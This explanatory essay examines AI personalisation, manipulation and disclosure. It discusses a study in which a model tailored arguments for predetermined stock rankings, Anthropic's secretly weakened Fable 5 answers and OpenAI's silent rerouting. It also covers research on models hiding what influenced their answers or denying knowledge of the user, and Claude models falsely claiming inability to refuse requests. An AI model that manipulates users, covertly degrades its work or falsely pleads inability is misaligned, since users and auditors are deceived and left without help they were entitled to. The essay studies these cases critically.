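| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% | 40.8% | 53.3% |
| Average movement towards the AI's ranking | 0.98 | 1.48 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| Felt influenced, out of 7 | 4.46 | 5.20 | 4.79 | 4.86 |
| Thought the AI's ranking was right, out of 7 | 5.38 | 5.42 | 5.46 | 5.35 |

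The researchers measured movement by adding up how many places each company was from its position in the AI's ranking, before and after the conversation, and taking the difference. If the AI favoured A, B, C and someone started with B, A, C, two companies were each one place out, so the distance was 2. Adopting the AI's order would count as a movement of 2, and the most anyone could move was 4.

Fitting the arguments to people's circumstances roughly doubled the odds that they would move further towards the AI. Matching their style had no reliable effect. The difference between 40.8 and 53.3 percent was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The model was also persuasive without personalisation, since 26.7 percent of the people who got neither kind changed their ranking.

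Participants noticed the tailoring although nobody had pointed it out. When they rated whether the recommendations seemed tailored to them and drew on information about them, the average was 5.57 out of 7 with tailoring and 3.39 without. They also felt more influenced when the recommendations were tailored, but their ratings of the AI's trustworthiness, intelligence and likeability, and of the correctness of its ranking, were not detectably higher. A company that judged its assistant by user ratings of these qualities would therefore have missed the effect.

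Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each company, from 0 to 100. On this finer scale, the conversation moved people towards the AI's favourite just as much with general arguments as with tailored ones, so the tailoring may have mostly reordered companies that people already considered nearly equal. The results should also be treated with caution because participants had no money at stake and decided immediately.

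Rahman and colleagues also emphasize that people who initially disagreed most with the AI moved furthest towards it while rating its ranking as less correct than others did. Part of this pattern is built into the measure, because people who already agree with the AI cannot move closer to it. The finding also compares different people, and those who agree from the start will naturally rate the AI's ranking highly, so it doesn't show that anyone adopted a ranking they thought was wrong.

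The main result is still troubling because the researchers rotated the rankings, so the recommendation was set before the model considered the user's circumstances. An honest financial adviser may mention a client's age, since someone about to retire has good reason to avoid risk, but the adviser looks at the client's circumstances before deciding what to recommend. The model might have told a 58-year-old nurse that her approaching retirement favoured company A. If the rotation had stopped one place later, it would have had to use the same retirement to argue for company B.

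Personality matching may work more slowly, if it works at all. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, 90 people recalled five moments from the past week and rated messages that a language model might have sent them then to encourage exercise. Individual messages informed by the recipient's personality were rated no better than the others. However, people who happened to get a larger share of personality-informed messages rated the whole set more favourably on most measures, by around 0.4 points out of 7 for qualities such as professionalism.

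The paper suggests that rapport builds up across messages. But the shares ranged only from 40 to 57 percent, and participants rated about 26 messages each, so the people at the two extremes differed by only four or five messages. The shares were also not random, because the model determined when to send one. So few messages, none of them noticeably better than the others, are unlikely to have changed people's opinion of the whole set.

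### Must manipulation be hidden?

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. On their view, influence is covert if people are not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. The idea is appealing because if I know that a salesman is flattering me, I can discount the flattery and make my own decision, but if I don't know, he influences my decision without my being able to object.

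Rahman's participants are a difficult case for this definition because they noticed the tailoring and felt its influence. A defender could point out that they were still deceived about something important, since the model presented its ranking as a considered judgement when it came from a rotation. But the researchers deceived all 240 participants in this way, so the deception can't explain why 59.2 percent of those who got tailored arguments changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 percent of those who got general ones. The extra influence came from the tailoring, which participants could see.

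The defender's better reply is that people may notice an influence without understanding it. A participant could see that the AI kept mentioning her job without realizing that it would have used her job to defend any of the six rankings. That is fair, but it stretches the idea of hiddenness a long way, since most people who watch an advertisement don't know exactly how it works on them either.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation does not have to be hidden. In one of his examples, from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, so that she will feel guilty and cancel. She may see what he is doing and cancel anyway. In another example, a woman who works in online marketing gets more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches.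 She knows why and tries to ignore them, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

Those who think manipulation must be hidden can reply that these women gave in to visible pressure or to bad reasons, as everyone does. Klenk's other objection is harder to answer. If manipulation must stay hidden, a trick stops being manipulation once its target sees through it, even though the trickster has done nothing differently. It also seems to follow that people who could have spotted the trick are partly to blame, and that governments should teach the public to be more alert instead of restraining the companies.

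Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. On this view, someone manipulates me if they aim to make me do, think or feel something, and choose their method without caring whether it shows me any reasons I may have for doing so. A father who is right that New York is dangerous still manipulates his daughter if he chooses guilt as his method because it works.

This fits the stock experiment better. The model gave participants real evidence, including points against the stocks it favoured. But it was instructed to bring in a person's job and income whatever the ranking was, so the purpose of that instruction could not have been to show people which ranking suited them. A commercial adviser built the same way, but favouring a sponsor's product instead of following the rotation, would be manipulative in Klenk's sense even if every sentence it wrote was true and it told customers it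 was using their data.

Klenk accepts that his definition of manipulation includes much ordinary selling, and parents who get small children to bed by whatever means work. He can accept this because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. Calling a practice manipulative therefore doesn't settle whether it is acceptable, and we still have to ask who benefits and whether the person could refuse. The definition is also hard for outsiders to apply to a company. To decide whether an app's reminders are manipulative, Klenk would ask whether its designers would have chosen those reminders even if the reminders gave users no reason to act, and only the designers' records or testimony could answer that.

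Neither definition seems to cover the advice to autistic users, because both require an aim and there may have been none. Nobody set out to keep these users at home. The advice came from patterns in the training data. It is closer to the prejudice of a doctor who tells older patients less without realising it. This is a different fault from manipulation, but not necessarily a less serious one, and a company that has read the results and leaves the pattern in place can no longer claim that it didn't know.

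Even if Klenk is right about what "manipulation" means, it matters whether influence is hidden. People can tell an assistant to stop using their income in its arguments only if they can see that it is doing so. Being careless about a person's reasons and hiding the influence from them are separate wrongs, and an assistant can commit both.

### What telling people can repair

Disclosing an influence often fails to remove it. Rahman and colleagues cite experiments in which people were still persuaded by a message after learning that an AI had written it or fitted it to their personality. Warning people that a writing assistant was biased did not cancel its effect on their opinions. Default options on forms also keep much of their effect when people are told about them. In the stock experiment, the tailoring still worked even though people recognised it for themselves.

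A notice saying "This answer is personalised" would therefore have done little for Rahman's participants, who already knew. It would have been more useful to tell them that the model would have generated a justification for any ranking it was given, which they didn't know. The researchers revealed this only after the experiment, so it is unclear how many participants would have changed their minds if they had known. There is some reason to expect this disclosure to have a larger effect than a notice about personalisation, because it removes the main reason to take the ranking seriously.

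Rahman and colleagues similarly recommend that an assistant arguing for an outcome show what the outcome is, whose goal it serves, and how personal information changed the argument. They also suggest showing an impersonal version of the advice next to the tailored one, which would probably help with unequal advice as well. Wohn's participants could discuss what the models had done because they saw the two answers side by side. An autistic user who reads "It's fine to rest" next to "Go for an hour" can choose between them without knowing about stereotypes in training data.

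Disclosure works best when the user knows more than the system does. The man who kept getting dresses knew he was a man, so showing him the guess and giving him a button to correct it solved the problem. Disclosure works less well when users seek advice because they don't know the subject. Participants who described themselves as beginner or intermediate investors felt more influenced by the AI than advanced investors did (5.14 against 4.29 out of 7), and their confidence rose more. They could see that the AI was using their personal details, but they were less able to judge its argument because they knew less about investing. They needed a recommendation made with their interests in mind, which a label cannot provide.

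Showing people what a chatbot has guessed about them can also make them uncomfortable. One of Chen's participants thought it might be discomforting for someone with little money to have to mark themselves as low status to get suitable answers. An assistant could avoid some of this by describing how it changed the answer without naming the category. For example, it could say "I've left out the more expensive options", so that the user knows what to ask for and isn't called poor.

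### Asking the model what it did

All of this depends on someone knowing how the model adjusted its answer. A user might ask the model, and the policy in *PresenceBench* relied on users doing so.

A model can fairly reliably tell users what information about them it is using when that information is in its instructions. The profiles in the stock experiment were text that GPT-5.4 received with each conversation, so it could have repeated them if allowed to. But when the adjustment comes from patterns in the model's internal activity, there is no text to repeat. Chen and colleagues built their dashboard partly because language models were already known to give convincing but often spurious explanations of their own answers.

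Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning often leaves out things that influenced the answer. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. A written hint ought to be easier to report than a vague impression that the user left school early, so reasoning that doesn't mention the user is poor evidence that the model's impression of the user had no effect on its answer.

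A model can also learn to deny what it knows about a user. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to write replies that suited a user of a particular gender while denying that it knew the user's gender. Asking the model directly didn't reveal this knowledge. One technique that worked well was to write the first words of a reply and let the model continue, which sometimes revealed what it had denied. The study shows that an assistant's answers can depend on a guess about the user that it leaves out when describing what it does. It doesn't show that commercial assistants lie about their users, because the researchers created this behaviour on purpose.

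Reading a model's internal activity avoids relying on what the model says about itself. When the early dashboard wrongly showed a man as a woman, it still correctly showed that the chatbot was treating him as one. But a probe detects only what its designers chose to look for, so a display of age, gender, education and status would not have revealed that the model took someone to be exhausted.

More recent tools can answer open questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, in *Activation Oracles* (2025), trained a language model to take in another model's internal activity and answer questions about it in ordinary language. It could recover facts that the other model had learned in training and that appeared nowhere in the conversation. In principle, someone could ask such a tool "What does the model assume about this user?" without listing the possibilities first. However, the tool is itself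 a language model and may give a fluent but wrong answer. It also needs access to the internal activity, which companies that keep their models private do not give to users.

The most dependable method for an outsider is still the one Wohn and colleagues used, which is to ask the same question many times and change only what the model is told about the person. The method doesn't require access to the model's internal activity or trust in its explanations. It can show that mentioning autism changes the advice about invitations, but not whether a particular user would have received a different answer in a past conversation. To find that out, the company would have to keep the conversation, run it again without the detail, and show the user both answers.

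## Claude Fable 5's hidden limits and their reversal

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time, with a hidden limit on helping people build cutting-edge language models. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would deliberately make the answers worse without telling the user. Unlike OpenAI's switch for distressed users, which was meant to benefit them, this limit was meant to withhold help.

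Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to a small number of trusted partners. The two are the same model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards, most of which were visible from the start. Classifiers, programs that sort requests by topic, flag risky work in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as distillation (using one model's output to train another). At launch, a flagged request went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice.

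Anthropic's launch announcement listed these subjects and promised that "users will be informed whenever this occurs". It left out the development of frontier (the most advanced) language models. Anthropic described that limit only on page 13 of its 319-page safety document, *System Card* (2026). *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original passage, in which Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic's examples of the affected work were the software for a model's first long stage of training, systems that spread training across many computers, and AI chip design.

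### What flagged users received

Press accounts disagree about what happened to a flagged request. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Fable 5 "would default to a less capable model", and Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* gives a similar account. But *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) described a "deliberately weakened answer" from Fable 5 itself.

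Goldman was right. Anthropic wrote in the original card that "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model", and in the revised card it describes the first version as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", meaning that the first version altered the model while the model was running.

Anthropic gave three examples of how it might impose these limits. It could change the user's prompt before the model read it, add a small set of extra trained weights, or use steering vectors, which push the model's internal numbers in a chosen direction. Chen and colleagues used a similar method to make a chatbot treat its user as poor. Early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, with what Anthropic called apparent distress. Anthropic found no increase in apparent distress with the version it launched.

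Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit affected about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the launch announcement as saying that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no fallback to Opus. The remaining sessions, fewer than 5 percent, switched to Opus visibly, so this figure doesn't measure the hidden limit.

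According to the announcement, Fable 5's performance in sessions without a fallback was "effectively the same as that of Mythos 5". This assurance also covered sessions in which only the hidden limit applied, since they had no fallback, even though the limit was meant to make performance worse.

A 0.03 percent share of all traffic is tiny, but the share would have been larger inside the affected organisations. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1 percent of organisations, and they used Fable 5 as much as the average organisation did, the limit would have applied to 30 percent of their traffic (0.03 ÷ 0.1). AI developers probably use it much more than average. At ten times the average, the share would be 3 percent, and a programmer whose coding agent sends hundreds of requests a day would still run into the limit several times a day.

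### The reversal

Objections began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who researches openly available models, called the policy "appalling". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* also quotes his view that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him is "categorically misaligned". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

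Some critics would have objected to an open refusal as well. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. Notifying users of the limits would not resolve that complaint, which is about who gets the help.

Late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic backed down on keeping the limits secret and announced that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity requests already did. It revised the system card on 11 June, replacing the original description and leaving only a note of the change and a short section on the model's welfare. The old wording is still easy to find because critics, including Willison (2026) in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, had copied it.

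Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, and it said it worried about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. A spokesperson later told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the company also didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips. These may be good reasons to refuse a request, and someone who has been refused knows to look for help elsewhere. But these reasons don't explain why Anthropic instead gave people poor answers that looked like Claude's best.

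### Narrow and hidden, or broad and visible

Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation for the secrecy in full in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that building one takes time. It could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release the model quickly "with very few false positives". The company now called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

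The reasoning is that each notice reveals something about where the limit lies, which helps anyone determined to get around it. The company therefore has to set the limit wider than the work it wants to stop, which also catches some innocent work. If nobody can see the limit, the company can set it closer to its real target.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hidden limit affects 300 requests in every million, 30 of them innocent. To stop the same 270 unwanted requests, a visible limit might need a margin that brings the total to 3,000. It would then affect 2,730 innocent requests, 91 times as many as the hidden limit.

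The early visible limits were broad. On the Wednesday after the launch, Understanding AI's reporter was switched to the weaker model just for asking "What is protein?", though Anthropic fixed this soon afterwards. Once the limit on AI development was visible, a commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* was switched to Opus 4.8 while checking some doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The commenter thought the work was so good that they would not have known about the switch without the notice. The mistake did this user very little harm, but it shows how hard it is to detect a limit from the quality of an answer.

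Counting innocent requests doesn't measure how much harm each mistake does. A researcher who sees the notice can rephrase the question, try another company's model or complain, while one who doesn't may spend a week building on bad advice. Complaints also help the company. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that Anthropic's classifiers had become more accurate partly because users reported false alarms. A company loses those reports when it hides a limit, as OpenAI did with its unannounced switch for distressed users. Outsiders would also have had trouble noticing if Anthropic had gradually widened the limit.

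The trade-off seems to have been mostly about time. Anthropic had spent months improving its safeguards for the launch, and it made its cybersecurity and biology safeguards visible, even though a determined person could do the most harm in those subjects. If secrecy had been essential against such people, Anthropic would have had more reason to hide those limits than the one on AI development.

Later events fit this explanation. When Anthropic made the limit visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. By September 2026, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* listed frontier language-model development among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. A visible limit can apparently become more accurate after its first week. But Anthropic gives no figures, so outsiders can't compare the visible limit with the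 hidden one.

### What hidden limits do to research

Suppose a researcher asks Fable 5 to write the code for two methods of training a small model. The hidden limit applies to the second request but not the first, and the second method does badly. An open refusal would have delayed her by an afternoon. Instead, she publishes the comparison, which partly reflects the effect of Anthropic's classifier, and other people drop the second method because of her paper. Or perhaps she publishes nothing because she decides that she explained the task badly or that the idea was never any good, just as callers blamed themselves when the telephone exchange connected them to wrong numbers.

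The problem is worse when the model itself is what researchers are studying. Visible limits also lower a model's scores, but they let people see why. In its system card, Anthropic reports results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical coding tasks:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% |
| Fable 5 | 84.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% |

Fable 5 scored lower than Mythos 5 on coding, although they are the same model. In 20.9 percent of Fable 5's attempts, a safeguard stopped it and Opus 4.8 finished the task. From that figure, readers can infer that the safeguards probably account for most of the difference. If the safeguards had instead worsened Fable 5's answers without disclosure, an outside tester would have seen only the lower score and concluded that the model was slightly worse at coding.

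UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a guide to the British AI Security Institute's testing software, explains that the software now records which model produced each answer. It can do so only because Anthropic marks each switch between models. During the first two days, such a record would have correctly named Fable 5 every time but would not have shown the hidden limits.

Anthropic was worried about how much a model can speed up AI research, and the hidden limit would have distorted measurements of that ability in particular. An independent group testing the public model might have found it of little use for building language models, and reassured people on that basis. METR, which evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5 before the launch, but most researchers have no access to that model.

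The limit also affected people whose requests it may never have touched. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* describes conversations with many friends in AI safety research in the first 24 hours. Almost none of them could work out whether their projects would trigger the limit, and they were reluctant to use Fable 5 at all. This evidence comes from one person's friends on one day, but their doubt was reasonable, because training a model to be safer involves much of the same software as training it to be more capable.

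### OpenAI's rerouting in February

OpenAI had faced a similar situation four months earlier. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) said that automated monitors would look for suspicious activity and that people doing security work "may be impacted". It didn't mention that OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, might answer them with a different model.

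A week later, a subscriber wrote in *Ask HN* (2026) that they had been working with Codex since the morning when, in the afternoon, it suddenly became much slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on detailed logs and found that an older model, GPT-5.2, was answering. It happened again even after the subscriber had completed OpenAI's verification for security work.

On OpenAI's forum, in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, another user complained of "false triggers" and quoted the company's plan to notify people when "they are being rerouted". OpenAI had evidently started rerouting people before the notices were ready. It had a more open method available, since its policy was to return an error message to developers who connected their own software to the model.

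The Codex subscriber could discover the switch because another model's name appeared in the logs, and that model was presumably working at full capability. Fable 5's users had neither advantage. But Anthropic had published its limit on the first day, whereas the Codex subscriber had to become suspicious and know where to look to learn of the rerouting.

### What users see now

Both companies now give notice of these limits. When Claude switches models, the user sees an explanation and the name of the model that wrote the answer. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged conversation then pauses so they can choose to edit the message or send it to the weaker model. The checks cover files, search results and saved memories, so a notice can appear because of something the user never typed. Developers receive a refusal that names its category, and Anthropic's list of categories includes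 "frontier_llm".

Developers can still pay for requests that the classifier wrongly flags, because Anthropic charges for refusals in this category even if the model hasn't written anything. It does so to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

OpenAI's help page for GPT-5.6, a model released later in 2026, describes a message telling users that a request needs extra safety checks and may take longer. The user can wait or retry with a faster, less capable model. OpenAI promises that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control", which leaves open whether it might do so by other means. After many flagged requests, the checks can also apply temporarily to everything the person asks. For developers, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes an error code, temporary limits on access and a way to appeal.

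These notices haven't ended the suspicion. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, one user asks for an example of a hidden switch and remarks that answers are never fully comparable. Another responds that OpenAI swaps models on its servers without leaving any trace, and that people can detect this by running the same test through a subscription and the pay-per-use version. The claim is unproven, and because this user treats the lack of a trace as part of the deception, it is hard to see what record would settle the argument.

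### Published but unmarked

Because Anthropic described the limit on Fable 5 in the system card, people could object to it, and they got it changed in two days. The limit applied to so little traffic, and its effects were so faint, that users might never have discovered it from the answers alone. Unfortunately, other companies might conclude that they should leave such limits out of their system cards.

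But Anthropic had announced the practice without marking any instance of it, so even readers of page 13 couldn't tell whether their own answers had been weakened. Those who read only the launch announcement were worse off. Anthropic had promised them a notice whenever Fable 5 fell back to another model, so they would naturally take the absence of a notice to mean that they were getting Fable 5's full effort. The researcher with the two training methods would have been wrong to believe this, and the safeguard was designed to keep her believing it. This is deception, even though the truth was available in a public document.

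Anthropic could reply that a published limit deters people without fooling anyone, since a competitor who knows that Fable 5 may give bad advice about building language models will probably use something else. That is true of competitors who read the card, but an open refusal would have deterred them just as well. The secrecy made a difference only to people who didn't know about the limit or who used the model anyway.

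It also makes silent help harder to accept. Someone who receives unannounced help can't inspect it, so they have to rely on the helper's goodwill. Arcesilaus's friend might have forgiven the bag of money under his pillow, but he would have thought differently about the gift if he had learned that Arcesilaus also secretly took money away whenever he disapproved of his friend's plans.

This limit concerned a few organisations that build AI, so the exhausted person with the rejected insurance claim had little to fear from it, and it would be silly to distrust every short answer because of it. But users have only the company's word for where such a limit ends, and a hidden limit on complaints about the company's business partners would look the same from the outside. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* quotes a reply in which Fable 5 wrote that the damage to trust was "not just for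 the targeted 0.03%" and that the technique had "no natural stopping point". The model had first searched the web for coverage of the dispute, so it may have been repeating the critics, who were right on this point.

A company that wants to keep some of its help silent could promise to mark every answer it has deliberately weakened. If outsiders could check that it kept this promise, the absence of a notice would be some evidence of good faith. But the company would have to decide which changes help users and which hinder them, and it may judge its own motives kindly. The five-sentence reply about the insurance claim was meant to help, yet it left out two of the three grounds for appeal. It would be safer for the company to mark any answer from which it has knowingly left out something substantial, whatever the reason. The assistant could still be gentler with a tired user without mentioning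 it, but it would have to tell them there was more to read.

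## What OpenAI's Model Spec and European law require to be disclosed

OpenAI's Model Spec comes fairly close to requiring ChatGPT to tell a tired user that there is more to read. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec and published the newest version on 29 October 2026. But no outside body enforces it, and OpenAI admits that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect" it. Regulators can enforce European law with large fines, but in the case of the insurance claim the law requires less than the Spec does.

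### OpenAI's promise to be open about changes

In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) promised "further transparency" when it adapts its models' behaviour "in significant ways", especially where people's fundamental rights could be at stake. One example is a change made through system messages, which are instructions OpenAI adds to a conversation and the user may not know about. The promise is among the Spec's "red-line principles", the commitments OpenAI treats as most basic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old version with the new one and found these principles unchanged.

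OpenAI doesn't define "significant". ChatGPT's unannounced switch to another model for distressed users in September 2025 seems to qualify. Smaller changes are harder to classify. OpenAI disclosed in its release notes that it had cut GPT-5.2's thinking time on 10 January 2026 and again on 3 February. It had also accidentally cut thinking time on the "Extended" setting, so for more than three weeks people who had asked for extra thinking got less of it than before.

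OpenAI announced another change on the day it published the new Spec. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects such notices, GPT-6 began giving more concise answers to people on the Free and Go plans, while the main model for Plus and Pro subscribers did not change. Anyone who wonders why their answers got shorter that week can look it up. But release notes describe changes made for everyone, or for everyone on a plan, so no one can learn from them that ChatGPT took a particular user to be exhausted at two in the morning.

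The promise also covers only OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages other companies that build on its models to do the same but doesn't require it, on the grounds that people can always use ChatGPT instead. This matters if the assistant belongs to the insurer that rejected the claim, because the insurer saves money whenever a customer doesn't appeal, and ChatGPT can't decide the claim instead. A broader red-line principle does bind every company using OpenAI's models, and prohibits using them for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy.

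### What a guess about the user may override

The Spec ranks instructions by authority. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. Instructions from OpenAI's system messages come next, then those from an app's developer, then those from the user. The Spec's own default rules also belong to one of these four levels or to a fifth, lowest level called guidelines.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default, but hints from the conversation, background knowledge or the user's history can override a guideline. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. OpenAI prefers to make as many rules as possible guidelines, partly to avoid being paternalistic. Oddly, this also lets the model adapt silently, acting on what it thinks the user wants without asking.

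The Spec doesn't allow personalisation to override anything above the guideline level. In the 2025 version, the rule against lying was a user-level default, which ranks above a guideline, and it covered misleading omissions as well as false statements. A user can lift the rule by asking for role play. A white lie that nobody asked for still breaks it, even if the model guesses that the user would rather not hear the truth.

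The October 2026 version reorganises the Spec around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that one of them, honesty and transparency, means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the Spec was revised because models increasingly have to use judgement in situations their instructions don't address. A model with more discretion will make more guesses about people, and OpenAI added several pages on how the model should handle those guesses.

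Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, summarises these pages for German companies. The model should weigh the benefit of using what it knows about a person against the risk that the information is out of date or misunderstood. It should keep what the user said separate from what it concluded, and it shouldn't treat a single request as a lasting preference unless the user says so. When something is unclear, sensitive or costly, it should state its assumption or ask. For example, an assistant that pays bills automatically should check with its user before paying a bill if the bank details have changed.

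Users should also never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. This is an admirable goal, but a company can meet it either by making sure personalised answers are better or by making sure users don't notice the personalisation. The Spec partly rules out the second approach by requiring the model to answer questions about its use of context fully and accurately, but this is only disclosure on request, which has its usual weaknesses.

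### The insurance claim under the Spec

The assistant in the insurance case could do several different things with its guess that the user is exhausted. The Spec treats them differently.

| What the assistant does | Position under the Spec |
|---|---|
| Gives all three grounds for appeal in plainer, shorter sentences | Permitted without notice |
| Gives one ground and offers the others | Permitted |
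| Gives one ground and deliberately lets the user think it is the only one | Forbidden as a misleading omission |
| Gives one ground after the user asked for all of them | Forbidden, because an explicit request outranks an inferred preference |
| Says "no particular reason" when the user asks why the answer is short | Forbidden |
| Remembers the user as someone who likes short answers | Forbidden unless the user says so |
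| Gives all three grounds but leaves out the weak point of each | Unclear |

The permissions in the table come mainly from the rules on style. The 2026 version drops most of the detailed guidance on style and leaves the model to follow users' preferences more closely. Mowshowitz also takes the new pages on context to mean that the model should use the information it has "silently or naturally" when possible. This is often just polite, since few people want to read "Because you mentioned your daughter's nut allergy" above every recipe.

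The last row is harder because the weak points may not matter to this user. Someone who only wants to know whether an appeal is possible doesn't need them tonight, but someone about to file one does. The Spec's best guidance here is a passage on paternalism, quoted by Mowshowitz, in which OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out that a user could later regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will later think as a decision the user has already made. Leaving out the weak points on the assumption that a tired user wouldn't want them, though a rested one would, looks like that kind of private decision.

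It could also count as an unclear and sensitive matter, in which case the assistant should state its assumption. It would be enough to write "I've kept this short; each ground has a weak point, and I can go through them", which doesn't mention tiredness. But OpenAI leaves it to the model to decide whether a case is unclear, and a model that is confidently wrong about the user will have no reason to ask. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so fail to teach the model what to do in hard cases. The example of the changed bank details supports his complaint, since almost anyone would check those before paying.

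### Saying "can't" instead of "won't"

A model can still tell white lies when a rule forbids them, even if nobody instructs it to. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't*, a 2025 post, describes Claude models claiming to be unable to do things they could do. It begins with a parent who tells a toddler the raisins are gone because that is easier than refusing to hand over the ones that are left. Adults do the same when they say they can't come to a party they could attend.

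The researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet whether it was "physically" able to draw pairs of pleasant and unpleasant subjects in ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters). They told it to set morality aside and said it didn't have to draw anything. It said it could draw a cat, a mango and a cute puppy with its tongue out, but denied being able to draw a bomb, tear gas or "a demonic half-starved zombie puppy". In some of these denials, it said it couldn't make ASCII art at all. In about three-quarters of the pairs, it said it could draw the pleasant subject but not the unpleasant one, and in no pair did it say the reverse.

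A second test, with Claude 3.5 Haiku, is harder to interpret. When the researchers asked the model to search for popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, it gave them a list for "delicious fish" and for robins singing. For "rotten fish" and robins fighting, it said that it couldn't search GitHub. This was true, because it had no internet access. The lists were more misleading, because the model presented what it remembered or made up as search results.

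The oddest case involved an early version of Claude that could operate a computer. One of the researchers, who had spent hours watching it browse Wikipedia and edit spreadsheets, asked a new copy to find photos of the researcher on the web. The copy said it couldn't access the internet. When the researcher asked what would happen if it clicked on the Firefox web browser, it offered to demonstrate and clicked on the text editor next to it instead.

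Anthropic makes no strong claim about how often this happens or why, and offers its comparisons with people only as illustrations. All the models are old, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet already did not show the pattern with ASCII art. Still, the post shows how training can produce a polite falsehood that nobody wrote into the instructions. An auditor who relied on the model's stated reasons would mistake its reluctance for inability.

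A false claim of inability can also leave the user worse off than an open refusal would. If an assistant refuses to discuss an appeal, the user can argue with it or go to an advice service, but if it says "I'm only able to give general information about claims", the user may believe that no assistant can do better and give up. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec, and falsely claiming to be unable to help is one of the clearest ways to break a rule with that name.

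### Deception and harm under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, dates from 2024 and has taken effect in stages. Article 5 bans certain practices outright. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that violates them can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5(1)(a) deals with deception, but it bans much less than the ordinary meaning of the word would suggest. A regulator would have to establish all of the following:

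1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
2. These have the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

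If the exhausted user reads the five sentences, concludes that the only ground for appeal is weak, and gives up, the third condition is met. The second probably is too, since a person who doesn't know about two of the three grounds can't make an informed decision about appealing. The first is debatable, because an instruction to write briefly for tired people isn't obviously a deceptive technique. The fourth depends on the size of the claim. Losing €200 for a pair of glasses is unlikely to count as significant harm, while losing €40,000 for an operation very likely would. The same omission could therefore be lawful for one customer and illegal for another, and the assistant's designers wouldn't know in advance which case applied.

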